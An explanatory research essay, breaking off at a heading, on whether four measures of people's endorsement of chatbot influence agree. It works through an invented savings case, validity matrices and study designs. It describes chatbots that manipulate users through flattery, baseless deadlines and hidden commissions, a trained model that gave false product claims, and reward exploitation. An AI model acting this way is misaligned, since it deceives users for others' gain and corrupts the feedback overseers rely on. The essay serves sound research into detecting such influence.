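# Agreement and conflict among measures of whether people endorse AI influence

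## What are the four measures, and what are they meant to measure?

People ask AI chatbots for advice on money, health, work and relationships, and some change their beliefs, preferences or choices as a result. If they thought these changes over, they would stand by some but resent others, because the advice served someone else or influenced them in a way they had not noticed. Endorsement means accepting, on reflection, both the change and how it came about.

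Nobody can observe endorsement directly, so researchers use four proxies for it. A debrief rating is the person's rating of the influence after researchers have explained what the AI was trying to do and how. Delayed reflection is the person's re-evaluation of the influence days, weeks or months later. A third-party verdict is a judgement of the influence by people who did not undergo it, or by a model used in their place. An accuracy-based judgement is a check on whether the resulting belief is true or the resulting choice meets the person's stated requirements.

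Researchers already evaluate AI systems with measures like these, and developers could also use them as rewards in training. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that this second use is riskier, because a model can learn to exploit the quirks of whatever score its developers reward. If the four measures disagree (psychologists would say they lack convergent validity), the choice among them determines which systems pass and what kind of influence training encourages.

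### A savings case

In an invented case, Nadia keeps £10,000 in an instant-access savings account that pays 3% a year. She asks a chatbot whether she could earn more, and mentions that her roof may need repairs within two years, so she wants to be able to withdraw the money without a charge. The chatbot recommends a two-year fixed account at 4.5%. It gives the correct rate and mentions once that early withdrawal costs £250. It also compliments her on thinking like an investor and says, without evidence, that the offer may disappear by Friday. It doesn't mention that the company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on every account opened. Nadia moves all her money that evening and gives the conversation a thumbs-up.

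The new account earns her £150 a year more, ignoring compound interest. If the roof holds for two years, she gains £300. If she has to take the money out after one year, the charge leaves her £100 worse off than if she had kept it in the old account.

| Measure | What it might record for Nadia | Favours the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Debrief rating | She learns of the commission and the baseless deadline, and rates the chatbot's influence 2 out of 7 | No |
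| Delayed reflection | Ten months later the roof is sound and the interest is building up; she says she is glad she moved the money | Yes |
| Third-party verdict | Three readers of the transcript find correct figures and a stated penalty, and call the advice fair | Yes |
| Accuracy-based judgement | The account charges for early withdrawal, which she had said she did not want | No |

None of these results has to be a mistake, but they are fragile. A leaking roof would probably reverse the result of the delayed reflection, and the readers could well reverse their verdict if a note about the commission were attached to the transcript.

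### Endorsing the result and endorsing the process

Part of the trouble is that a person can endorse the result, here the money in a fixed account, or the process, here the way the chatbot got Nadia to put it there. She might say that she would keep the account but resents the part about Friday. Or she might say that the chatbot argued fairly but the account was still wrong for her. Full endorsement covers both the result and the process, and a researcher who only asks "do you stand by this?" leaves her to decide which one she is answering about.

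Jones and Bergen, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how they influence a person. Rational persuasion uses open argument, so the person understands how and why her belief changed and can come to endorse it as her own. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions, and she feels "played" if she finds out.

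*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) observes that a person can end up materially better off and still lose autonomy, which depends on freedom from whatever undermines her capacity to reflect and decide rationally. It also allows that rational persuasion can respect someone's autonomy and still harm them. One of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, is the painted lines on some German motorways. The lines get closer together as drivers approach a hazard, so drivers feel that they are speeding up and slow down without deciding to. Most drivers would presumably be glad of the result, but asking them about it would not reveal whether they accept an optical illusion as the means.

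An experiment on manipulative advice suggests that the two can move by different amounts. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a hidden, harmful objective. For example, the agent might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants saw live warnings that named the agent's tactics and incentives. Before any debrief, they rated the agent 0.85 standard deviations less ethical than the others did, but their intention to act on its advice was only 0.52 standard deviations lower. The comparison is descriptive, and an intention to act is not quite an endorsement of a result. Still, we would expect this difference if some people came to distrust the agent but kept its advice.

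### What each measure depends on

A debrief gives people facts about the process that influenced them, so the ratings they give afterwards tend to reflect that process. After the conversation, Smith and colleagues told participants that the agent had been instructed to manipulate them, and revealed its hidden incentive. Participants then repeated five ratings from earlier in the session: how accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful the advice was, and whether they planned to act on it. The ratings became less favourable both among participants who had seen warnings and among those who had not, but three of the five worsened more in the unwarned group, for whom the manipulation was news. None of the five ratings directly measures whether participants accept how their beliefs changed, and the researchers measured those beliefs only before the debrief, so their data cannot show whether anyone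 reversed the change afterwards.

Researchers can also ask participants about the result of the influence after a debrief. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When a chatbot openly pushed those titles, 61% of participants chose one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. Participants then decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead, learned which titles were sponsored, and decided again. In the three groups that faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points after this disclosure, and the large majority of those who had first kept the book did so again.

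This is close to asking Nadia, once she knows about the commission, whether she wants to leave her money where it is. It doesn't show whether people accepted the chatbot's methods, since a reader can dislike the sales pitch and still want the novel. Only 30% to 39% of each group initially kept the book, and we can learn very little from the second decision of anyone who took the dollar both times.

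What the debrief contains matters as much as what the researcher asks next. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on belief change in manipulative conversations, participants learned of the hidden incentive and then rated how far they agreed that it was morally wrong, so they were judging the incentive. Nadia could accept a commission as ordinary business and still object to the deadline, but only if someone tells her that the deadline was baseless. The order of disclosure may matter as well. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies in stages, because knowing them could alter participants' accounts of what had happened. Participants can also fail to take in a debrief, as some did with a different kind of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). About a fifth of the participants who received a notice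 of the chatbot's persuasive intent failed to recall it correctly.

Delayed reflection tends to measure the result more than the process. By the time Nadia looks back, she has lived with the account for months, and the compliments have probably faded. Jones and Bergen suggest having users evaluate a conversation only after they have experienced its consequences. In their example, a model recommends one of three articles, and the user reads all three, then judges how well the model drew out and respected her preferences. Unlike Nadia, this user is asked about the process and gets to try the alternatives. Nadia never finds out how she would have felt with her money in the old account.

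*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change people's preferences, gives the idea a formal shape. Write τ for the course that events actually took, and θ_T for the person's preferences at some later time T. Reflective endorsement is then

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

where D_refl stands for how far she supports that course of events, rather than rejecting it, when she judges by the preferences she holds at T. Somebody has to choose T before the score has a value. Nadia at ten months, with a dry ceiling, and Nadia at fourteen months, with a bucket on the landing, could give the same conversation different scores, though nothing about the chatbot's conduct has changed. The paper mentions requiring endorsement over a whole window of time as an alternative, and adopts a single fixed date for simplicity.

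A harder problem with θ_T is that if Nadia has kept talking to the chatbot for ten months, her later preferences about her savings may be partly a result of its influence. Jones and Bergen raise this as an unresolved difficulty for training, because a model that can influence people's preferences can influence its own reward.

Outside observers usually work from a transcript, which shows the process of influence but not most of its consequences. Even the process can be hard to judge from a transcript. Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulative tactics and hidden incentives from the text of conversations alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the agent's replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.01 to 0.11, barely better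 than chance. The team dropped that approach and had the agent plan its tactic before each reply, which gave the warnings a firmer basis. Naming a tactic is a narrower task than judging whether the influence was acceptable, so these figures are a reason for caution about transcripts, but not an estimate of how often observers disagree in general.

Jones and Bergen likewise warn that a transcript may not contain enough information to distinguish harmful behaviour. Gabriel and colleagues' considerations for judging influence include the influencer's intent, who benefits, and what the relationship between the parties leads people to expect, and much of that lies outside the text. Nadia's three readers, for example, could not see the commission. But observers can also know more than the person concerned. Jones and Bergen cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra's proposal to have interactions rated by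 evaluators who have different views or better information than the user. A retired bank manager might have questioned the Friday deadline at once. Still, observers cannot supply Nadia's own acceptance; they can at best predict it or give an opinion about whether she ought to accept.

The accuracy check covers only the result and requires a fact to compare it with. A researcher can look up whether the fixed account pays 4.5%, but not whether Nadia ought to care more about interest than about easy access. A check on a choice therefore has to start from requirements that she has stated.

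Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) built such a check in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Each participant played an investor from a written profile containing three preferences, such as steady dividends. A financial expert scored four stocks from 0 to 3 against those preferences to produce a correct ranking. Participants discussed each stock with an AI adviser and then ranked the four, and the researchers correlated the two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.48 when a personalised adviser had identified more than half of the investor's preferences. It averaged −0.23 when the adviser had not, so those participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks. The study was small, with 60 people in the final data, and participants could not endorse a choice in the sense that matters for Nadia because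 the preferences belonged to a character they were playing.

Other benchmarks use a standard that doesn't come from the person's own requirements. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes a study of AI money advice that took its standard of a good decision from a model of how people's incomes, jobs, investments and taxes typically develop over their lives. A benchmark like that might approve of Nadia's new account because it pays extra interest, even though her own condition about charges rules it out. In ordinary speech, both kinds of check would count as accuracy checks, but the definition here covers only checks against the person's own requirements.

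Accuracy also does not measure how a system influences people. Jones and Bergen note that a system that produced only true statements could still mislead, by picking facts that favour one side or by inviting an inference that the facts do not support.

### Approval, belief change and taking the advice

Studies often report an approval rating, which is simpler than any of the four measures. It is a satisfaction score or thumbs-up given at the time, before any debrief. Nadia's thumbs-up is an example, and she gave it without knowing about the commission. People can approve more of an adviser whose advice is worse. When Takayanagi and colleagues compared two adviser personalities, participants were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings after talking to it matched the expert's less closely (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26).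 In a study that Stanford (2026) summarises, people who consulted flattering chatbots about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, and still preferred the agreeable AI. Salvi and colleagues found that people who shopped by chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures belief change on a scale from 0 to 100. It distinguishes strengthening a view that a person already leaned towards, or was neutral about, from flipping across the midpoint, and compares the odds of each with those in a group that had no AI. If Nadia's agreement with "I should lock my savings away" went from 30 to 70, she would count as a flip whether the chatbot had reasoned with her or rushed her. Belief change therefore shows that influence worked,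 but is a poor sign of whether she endorses it. Growing confidence is no better a sign. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's objective without warnings and 3.3 points with them, yet confidence in the final belief rose by about 11 points in both groups.

Acting on advice has the same limitation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Their well-being did not improve. Some may have followed the advice because they endorsed it, and others because they had no other plan. Nadia moved her money within hours, before she had reflected at all.

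## How would one test whether the measures agree?

Nadia's four results show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. To find out how often, researchers need two or more of the measures from many people. They usually summarise the agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when scores on two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when there is no such relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, a study of agreement also has to report averages. For example, if a debrief took exactly two points off everyone's rating, the ratings before and after would correlate perfectly, even if many people had gone from approving to objecting.

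A high correlation between two measures of endorsement is evidence of convergent validity, but it isn't sufficient, because both might be measuring how much people like the assistant. Researchers also need discriminant validity, which here means that measures of endorsement should correlate less with measures of liking than with each other. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes checking both kinds of validity at once. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Campbell and Fiske call for at least two of each because every score mixes the trait with the method used to measure it, and researchers can't separate the two with a single trait or a single method.

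### A small matrix

Suppose several hundred people talk to an assistant about money. After a debrief, they rate how much they endorse its influence and how much they like the assistant. They give both ratings again months later. Three readers also judge from each transcript whether the influence was acceptable and how much the person liked the assistant. All the numbers below are invented. Each number in brackets is a reliability, the share of a measure's variation that is not random error.

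| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement, debrief rating | (0.75) | | | | | |
| 2. Liking, debrief rating | 0.57 | (0.80) | | | | |
| 3. Endorsement, delayed reflection | 0.52 | 0.36 | (0.70) | | | |
| 4. Liking, delayed reflection | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.51 | (0.75) | | |
| 5. Endorsement, third-party verdict | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 | (0.50) | |
| 6. Liking, third-party verdict | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 | (0.50) |

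Endorsement after the debrief correlates at 0.52 with endorsement months later, and readers' judgments correlate at 0.25 with each. From these correlations alone, a researcher might report that the two endorsement measures agree fairly well and that the readers' judgments agree less with both.

The rest of the table makes that conclusion doubtful. Endorsement and liking correlate at 0.57 after the debrief, so someone's endorsement rating then predicts how much she likes the assistant that day better than it predicts whether she will endorse its influence later. Endorsement at the debrief also correlates at 0.36 with liking months later, although the trait and the timing both differ. When the readers supply one of the two scores, the equivalent correlations are only 0.07 and 0.08. The obvious explanation is that the same person gave both ratings, probably on the same seven-point scale, and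 some people give high marks to everything. Agreement that comes from a common source or format is called shared-method variance.

A rough way to allow for it is to subtract the correlation between different traits from the correlation between measures of the same trait. For the two sets of self-ratings, 0.52 minus 0.36 leaves 0.16. For either self-rating and the readers' verdict, 0.25 minus 0.08 or 0.07 leaves 0.17 or 0.18. The self-ratings then no longer look closer to each other than to the readers' verdict.

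Campbell and Fiske wanted two measures of the same trait to correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. The invented matrix meets both criteria. It fails their third, that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that use the same method. They thought most real matrices would fail it too. Their last criterion, which requires at least three traits, is that the traits are related to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

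Real data can look much worse. In one of the early studies that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13.

Evaluations of AI systems have the same problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks agreed more when they measured the same concept or when they used the same scoring format. A shared format predicted agreement better, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into just two, scored by a language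 model or not, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. A researcher who has one language model read the transcripts and another judge people's written reflections should therefore expect some agreement that has nothing to do with endorsement.

### What the matrix can miss

Subtracting the background correlation assumes that endorsement and liking are not closely related. If people do tend to endorse influence from assistants they like, some of the 0.36 reflects that tendency rather than the method. Campbell and Fiske suggested including traits that ought to be independent. A researcher could add people's confidence with computers, which has no obvious connection to endorsing advice about savings. A correlation between the two would then be clearer evidence of a habit of giving high or low marks.

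Calling time a "method" can also mislead. Researchers sometimes treat two dates as two methods, as in *Psychometric Properties of Flourishing Scales From a Comprehensive Well-Being Assessment*, where convergent validity meant stability between two surveys. But Nadia learns something between the debrief and the tenth month, so she may have good reason to change her answer. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that differences between occasions or informants often deserve study in their own right, and they adapt the matrix to let researchers examine these differences as closely as the traits.

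The matrix also cannot reveal errors that all the methods share about one trait. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, three language models rated 1,626 occupations on six dimensions of vocational interest. Their ratings of the same dimension correlated at 0.95 on average, while ratings of different dimensions had an average correlation close to zero, which is nearly the ideal pattern. But the models had overlapping training data and used the same prompt, so the paper treats the result as evidence that the models agreed, not that they were right. Likewise, if three models all treated flattery as harmless, their ratings of flattering advice would agree and the matrix would not reveal the shared error. According to *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, each source may be flawed, but ideally the sources should be "differently flawed".

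The accuracy-based judgement has no row in the table because accuracy checks can't measure how much someone likes an assistant. Researchers can still correlate the judgement with the other measures of endorsement, but they can't use liking to find out how much of its result comes from the method. They could instead have the same checkers score something else about each conversation, such as whether the assistant's arithmetic was correct.

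### How random error weakens a correlation

Shared methods can make agreement look stronger than it is, and random error makes it look weaker. Perhaps a participant was tired, or a reader misread a sentence. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with recognising in 1904 that such errors pull correlations towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

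observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose that the readers' verdict and the delayed reflection would correlate at 0.6 if both were free of random error. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, as in the matrix, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. A low correlation therefore doesn't establish that two measures capture mostly different things unless both are known to be reliable.

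Researchers can correct for random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This raises the correlation between the readers' verdict and the delayed reflection from 0.25 to 0.42, and the correlation between the debrief rating and the delayed reflection from 0.52 to 0.72. The 0.72 is no more trustworthy than the 0.52, because the correction removes only random error. If a rater is consistently generous, that generosity counts towards reliability and remains in the corrected figure.

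*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 language models' answers to questions about their own behaviour with 151 people's ratings of samples of that behaviour on five traits. Because the human ratings were not fully reliable, even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The average correlation was 0.09. After correction for error in both measures, four of the five correlations still lay between −0.18 and 0.26, so unreliability does not explain those results. The fifth, for verbosity, rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but with only 25 models the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero.

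Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on a warning that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement. More readers per transcript would help. If one reader's verdict has reliability r, the average of n readers has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A figure of 0.25 for a single reader would give the matrix's 0.50 for three readers and 0.75 for nine, assuming the readers' errors are independent. But if none of the nine can see the commission, they will all make the same mistake about Nadia's chatbot, and averaging will only make that mistake more consistent.

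Researchers can estimate the reliability of accuracy scores by having two checkers score the same choices independently. For a debrief rating, they can ask several questions about endorsement and compare one half of the answers with the other half. Asking the same question again a month later would not work, because the person may have changed her mind, and the formula would treat that change as error.

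### Agreement between people and agreement between models

Two measures can agree about which assistant is better but disagree about which people endorse its influence. In the invented example below, four people talk to each of three assistants and rate its influence on a seven-point scale, once after a debrief and again months later. Both sets of scores list the people in the same order.

| Assistant | Debrief ratings | Delayed reflection | Average on each measure | Correlation across the four people |
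|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| C | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 and 5 | 0 |

The assistants' average scores on the two measures correlate perfectly, but among the users of any one assistant, the correlation is zero. Pooling all twelve people regardless of assistant gives a correlation of 0.40, which mixes the other two figures and describes neither the assistants nor the people well.

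A developer choosing between A and C could use either measure, but someone who wants to know whether Nadia will stand by the influence on her cannot substitute the debrief rating for her later view. Measures can also agree about experimental conditions while disagreeing about individuals within each condition. For example, a study might find that open argument scores higher than hidden pressure on every measure, even though the measures rank the people in each condition differently. If each person has several conversations, researchers can also test whether the measures agree about which of their conversations each person endorses most, so that differences between generous and severe raters do not affect the result.

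Researchers who evaluate machine-written text already report agreement at more than one level. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the two usual formulas. Let X and Y be tables of scores from two measures, with a row for each of n text samples and a column for each model, and let C be a correlation. Then

sample-level agreement = (1/n) × Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level agreement = C(X̄, Ȳ)

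The sample-level formula correlates the models' scores on each sample and averages the results. The system-level formula averages each model's scores across the samples, then correlates those averages. For conversations with an assistant, a sample would be one request that several models had answered.

Agreement often differs between whole systems and single outputs. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores for text, reports that these scores match human judgement better for whole systems than for single sentences. *References Matter* (2025) found generally higher agreement for systems than for individual summaries in one of its datasets. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), most automatic scores ranked the systems exactly as people did. This may be weak evidence of agreement, because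 the correlations in its table are mostly 1, 0.33 or −0.33, values typical of ranking very few systems. With three systems, two unrelated measures would produce the same order one time in six.

### One underlying state, or several components?

When two measures fail to agree even after correction, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering several explanations. Both methods may be poor, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For the four measures of endorsement, the last possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets.

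Psychologists often assume that the thing they want to measure causes the scores. A fever raises the reading on two different thermometers, so the readings should agree. Applied to endorsement, this means that each score xᵢ depends on one underlying endorsement E:

xᵢ = λᵢE + εᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly measure i responds to endorsement, and εᵢ is error. If the λs are all positive and the errors independent, all four measures should correlate.

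The alternative is to treat the measures as components that together make up acceptable influence, A:

A = w₁D + w₂R + w₃T + w₄C

Here D, R, T and C are the debrief rating, delayed reflection, third-party verdict and accuracy check, and the weights w are how much each should count. Desai and colleagues give the Apgar score as an example of such a composite. Doctors use it to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, which need not correlate. Such a composite can be sound even if its components are unrelated.

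Dropping a measure to save money has different consequences under the two views. Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that dropping one effect of a common cause may make the result less reliable but largely preserves its meaning, whereas dropping a component can change what the score means. Without the accuracy check, a score for acceptable influence would no longer reflect whether Nadia's account met her own condition.

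Four measures allow a partial test of the common-cause view. If scores are standardised and one state causes them all, the correlation between any two measures equals the product of their λs. The textbook chapter's example has λs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two measures then correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, and the product of these correlations is 0.30. The other two ways of pairing the measures give 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which also come to 0.30. If these products differed by more than chance in real data, that would count against a single cause with independent errors. The comparison needs at least four measures, which is a good reason to collect all four.

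Passing the test would not prove that endorsement is a single state. Kruasom points out that shared methods and other causal structures can produce similar correlations, and that researchers have to argue for their view of what they are measuring before looking at the statistics. A failed test would also be inconclusive, because the debrief rating and delayed reflection come from the same person and may share errors.

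For the four measures here, a mixture of the two views seems most plausible. Nadia's debrief rating and her later reflection are both answers she gives, so her endorsement can affect both. It can't affect whether the account charges for early withdrawal, though the charge might affect her endorsement once she notices it. Her private acceptance also doesn't cause the verdict of readers who see only the transcript, although they may be responding to the same flattery or sound reasoning that she did. Researchers should therefore expect the two self-ratings to agree at least somewhat, but should test whether those ratings agree with the readers' verdict and the accuracy check. If the readers or the checkers disagree with Nadia, that alone doesn't mean any of the measures is a bad measure of what it covers.

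### A study that would settle the matter

No published study appears to have used all four measures on the same people. A study that did could show how closely the measures agree and how much of that agreement comes from shared methods. It could not establish how much weight each component should have, because that is a question of value.

The researchers would begin by having participants write down what they need from a decision, for use in the accuracy check. Then they would randomly assign each person to a conversation with a known kind of influence. A simple version would independently vary whether the assistant argues openly or applies hidden pressure, and whether it recommends an option that meets the person's requirements. Each combination should produce a different pattern across the four measures. The conversations should also vary because, as Campbell and Fiske warn, a restricted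 range of scores lowers correlations. If every conversation contained honest, suitable advice, nearly everyone might endorse it, leaving little variation to study. But because differences between the conditions will make scores rise or fall together, the researchers should also calculate the correlations within each condition, as with the users of a single assistant.

The timing of the debrief also has to be random, because learning about a hidden commission will probably change how someone looks back on the conversation. One group would get the debrief immediately and rate the influence. Another would get it only after giving a delayed reflection. The difference between the two groups' reflections would show how much the early debrief and rating had changed them. A third group could hear the facts at once but give no rating until later. This would separate the effect of knowing the facts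 from the effect of having already given a rating, since people may remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent. Postponing a debrief leaves some people misinformed for months, so the decisions would have to be low-stakes and easy to reverse, and everyone would need to learn the truth by the end.

Readers of the transcripts should not know which condition a conversation belongs to or how the participant rated it. Campbell and Fiske describe an assessment of trainee clinical psychologists in which the staff's ratings agreed best with those of the trainees' teammates. One likely reason is that the staff could look at the teammates' ratings. Giving a random half of the readers the facts from the debrief would help show whether readers disagree with participants because they judge differently or because they know less. Separate checkers, who have not seen anyone's ratings, should compare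 each choice with the requirements the participant wrote down. The other raters would all score liking too, and perhaps an unrelated trait, to complete the matrix.

Dropout could bias the result if the people who most resent the influence are the least likely to answer a follow-up. Researchers can compare the debrief ratings of those who answered and those who didn't, and give more weight to the answers of people who resemble the missing ones. They should also report how much the correlation would change if the missing people had answered very differently. These steps don't help much if most participants drop out, so researchers should budget from the start for reminders and payment for the final survey.

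To estimate a correlation of about 0.3 to within 0.05 in either direction, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n ≈ (1.96 × (1 − 0.3²) / 0.05)² ≈ 1,270 people

That is the number who have to complete both measures. If a quarter drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 1,700. To get an equally precise estimate for each debrief group, they need that many in each, or about 3,400 people for two groups. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 widens the margin from 0.05 to about 0.08, even if the reliabilities are known exactly.

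These numbers apply when measures are compared across people. When they are compared across models, the sample size is the number of models, however many people talk to each one. With 25 models, as in Contreras's study, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.36 around a correlation of 0.3. With the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested, the margin would still be about 0.25.

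## Do people still endorse the influence after a debrief, or after time has passed?

A simpler alternative to that full study is to ask the same person twice, early and late. If Nadia's second answer differs from her first, there are three possible reasons. She may have learned how the chatbot influenced her, for instance because someone told her about the commission. She may have learned how her choice turned out. Or time may simply have passed, and the effect of the compliments has faded and she has got used to the account.

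These changes can move ratings in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that savers rate a chatbot's influence at 5 out of 7 on average straight after the conversation. A similar group who hear about the commission give it 3.5, and another group who hear that their money has grown give it 5.5. If the two effects simply added together, people who hear both would give it 4. If they actually give it 4.5, the good news has softened their reaction to the commission. A researcher who had only the 5 and the 4.5 would report a fall of half a point and miss the 1.5-point drop among people who heard only about the commission.

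Most experiments change only one or two of these things, so a "late" rating in one study may have little in common with a "late" rating in another.

### Learning how the choice turned out

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people see the outcome of a choice without waiting for it. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots to produce answers that evaluators rate highly, and suspected that it goes wrong when evaluators rate advice before seeing its results. So they trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer. The simulated customer judged each conversation with one version as soon as it had decided what to buy, and with the other only after seeing whether the product met its requirement.

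The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 people, 100 per version, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants saw a list of products without their features and were given a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. They could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

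| | Version trained on immediate feedback | Version trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is close to an accuracy-based judgement, adjusted for price. It is −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. If the product is suitable, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid. The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return what they bought.

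Before people knew the outcome, they were about equally satisfied with the two versions, and if anything slightly happier with the one that gave worse advice. Afterwards, satisfaction with that version fell by more than a point, while satisfaction with the other barely changed. The fall was presumably larger among buyers, since people who had bought nothing learned nothing new.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether people's immediate ratings correlated with true utility, and found a significant correlation for the version trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). With 100 people in each group, the p-values imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07, though the second could be positive or negative. Even for the version trained with hindsight, an immediate rating was a weak guide to how well an individual had done. The researchers tested each correlation against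 zero but did not test whether the two differed from each other. If both are positive, the difference is borderline significant.

The difference in average ratings is much clearer, although it depends on only ten scenarios. The researchers generated the chatbot's replies in advance, so the 100 people who used each version all reacted to the same small set of answers.

Whether early and late ratings agree seems to depend on the adviser as well as the measure. People rated both chatbots on the same scale at the same point in the task, but only one chatbot later disappointed them much more than those ratings suggested. If a developer finds that thumbs-up ratings predict later satisfaction with today's model, they can't assume this will still hold after training the next model on thumbs-ups.

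Between the two ratings, people could learn about the chatbot's accuracy as well as the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the version trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when nothing on the list did. Someone who bought one and then learned the truth would discover both that the television was unsuitable and that the chatbot had given her false information. She might lower her rating for either reason. But she would not learn that the chatbot's training had rewarded immediate satisfaction, so her second rating falls short of a debrief rating. It is also not a delayed reflection, because the experiment had no waiting period.

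### Why early ratings can mislead

The explanation that Liang and colleagues offer is that an early rating is partly a prediction. When Nadia gives a thumbs-up on the first evening, she is judging how she expects the account to work out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Their argument compares two ways of valuing advice, which in simplified form are

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s)

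hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is one way things might go, and U(s) is how good that would be for her. In the first formula, b(s | z) is the probability she gives to s when the conversation has left her in state of mind z. In the second, P(s) is a probability that the conversation can't affect.

Suppose the true chance that Nadia will have to take her money out after a year is 50%. She gains £300 if she doesn't and loses £100 if she does, so the new account is worth £100 to her on average. If the chatbot had also assured her that roofs like hers rarely leak, she might have put the chance at 10% and valued the account at £260. The reassurance would raise the value she bases her rating on by £160 without increasing her savings.

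If developers train a system on ratings like these, they reward it for being reassuring. Hindsight ratings remove much of that reward, because half of the people in Nadia's position would have had a loss by the time they rated the chatbot, whatever it had said about their roofs. Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcomes during training. Its predictions could be wrong, but they didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so training didn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort them.

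This argument applies only to the part of a rating that is a prediction. People who rate a conversation in hindsight still remember it, and may rate an adviser higher for being charming. The formulas also assume that the person's preferences stay fixed, so they don't cover a chatbot that persuades Nadia to care less about easy access to her money.

Real hindsight is also limited, because Nadia sees only one outcome rather than an average over all possible outcomes, and people seldom find out about the option they passed up. The shoppers who bought nothing never learned whether the list had included a suitable product, so a chatbot that wrongly discouraged them from buying would not have received a lower second rating for it.

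### Learning about the influence

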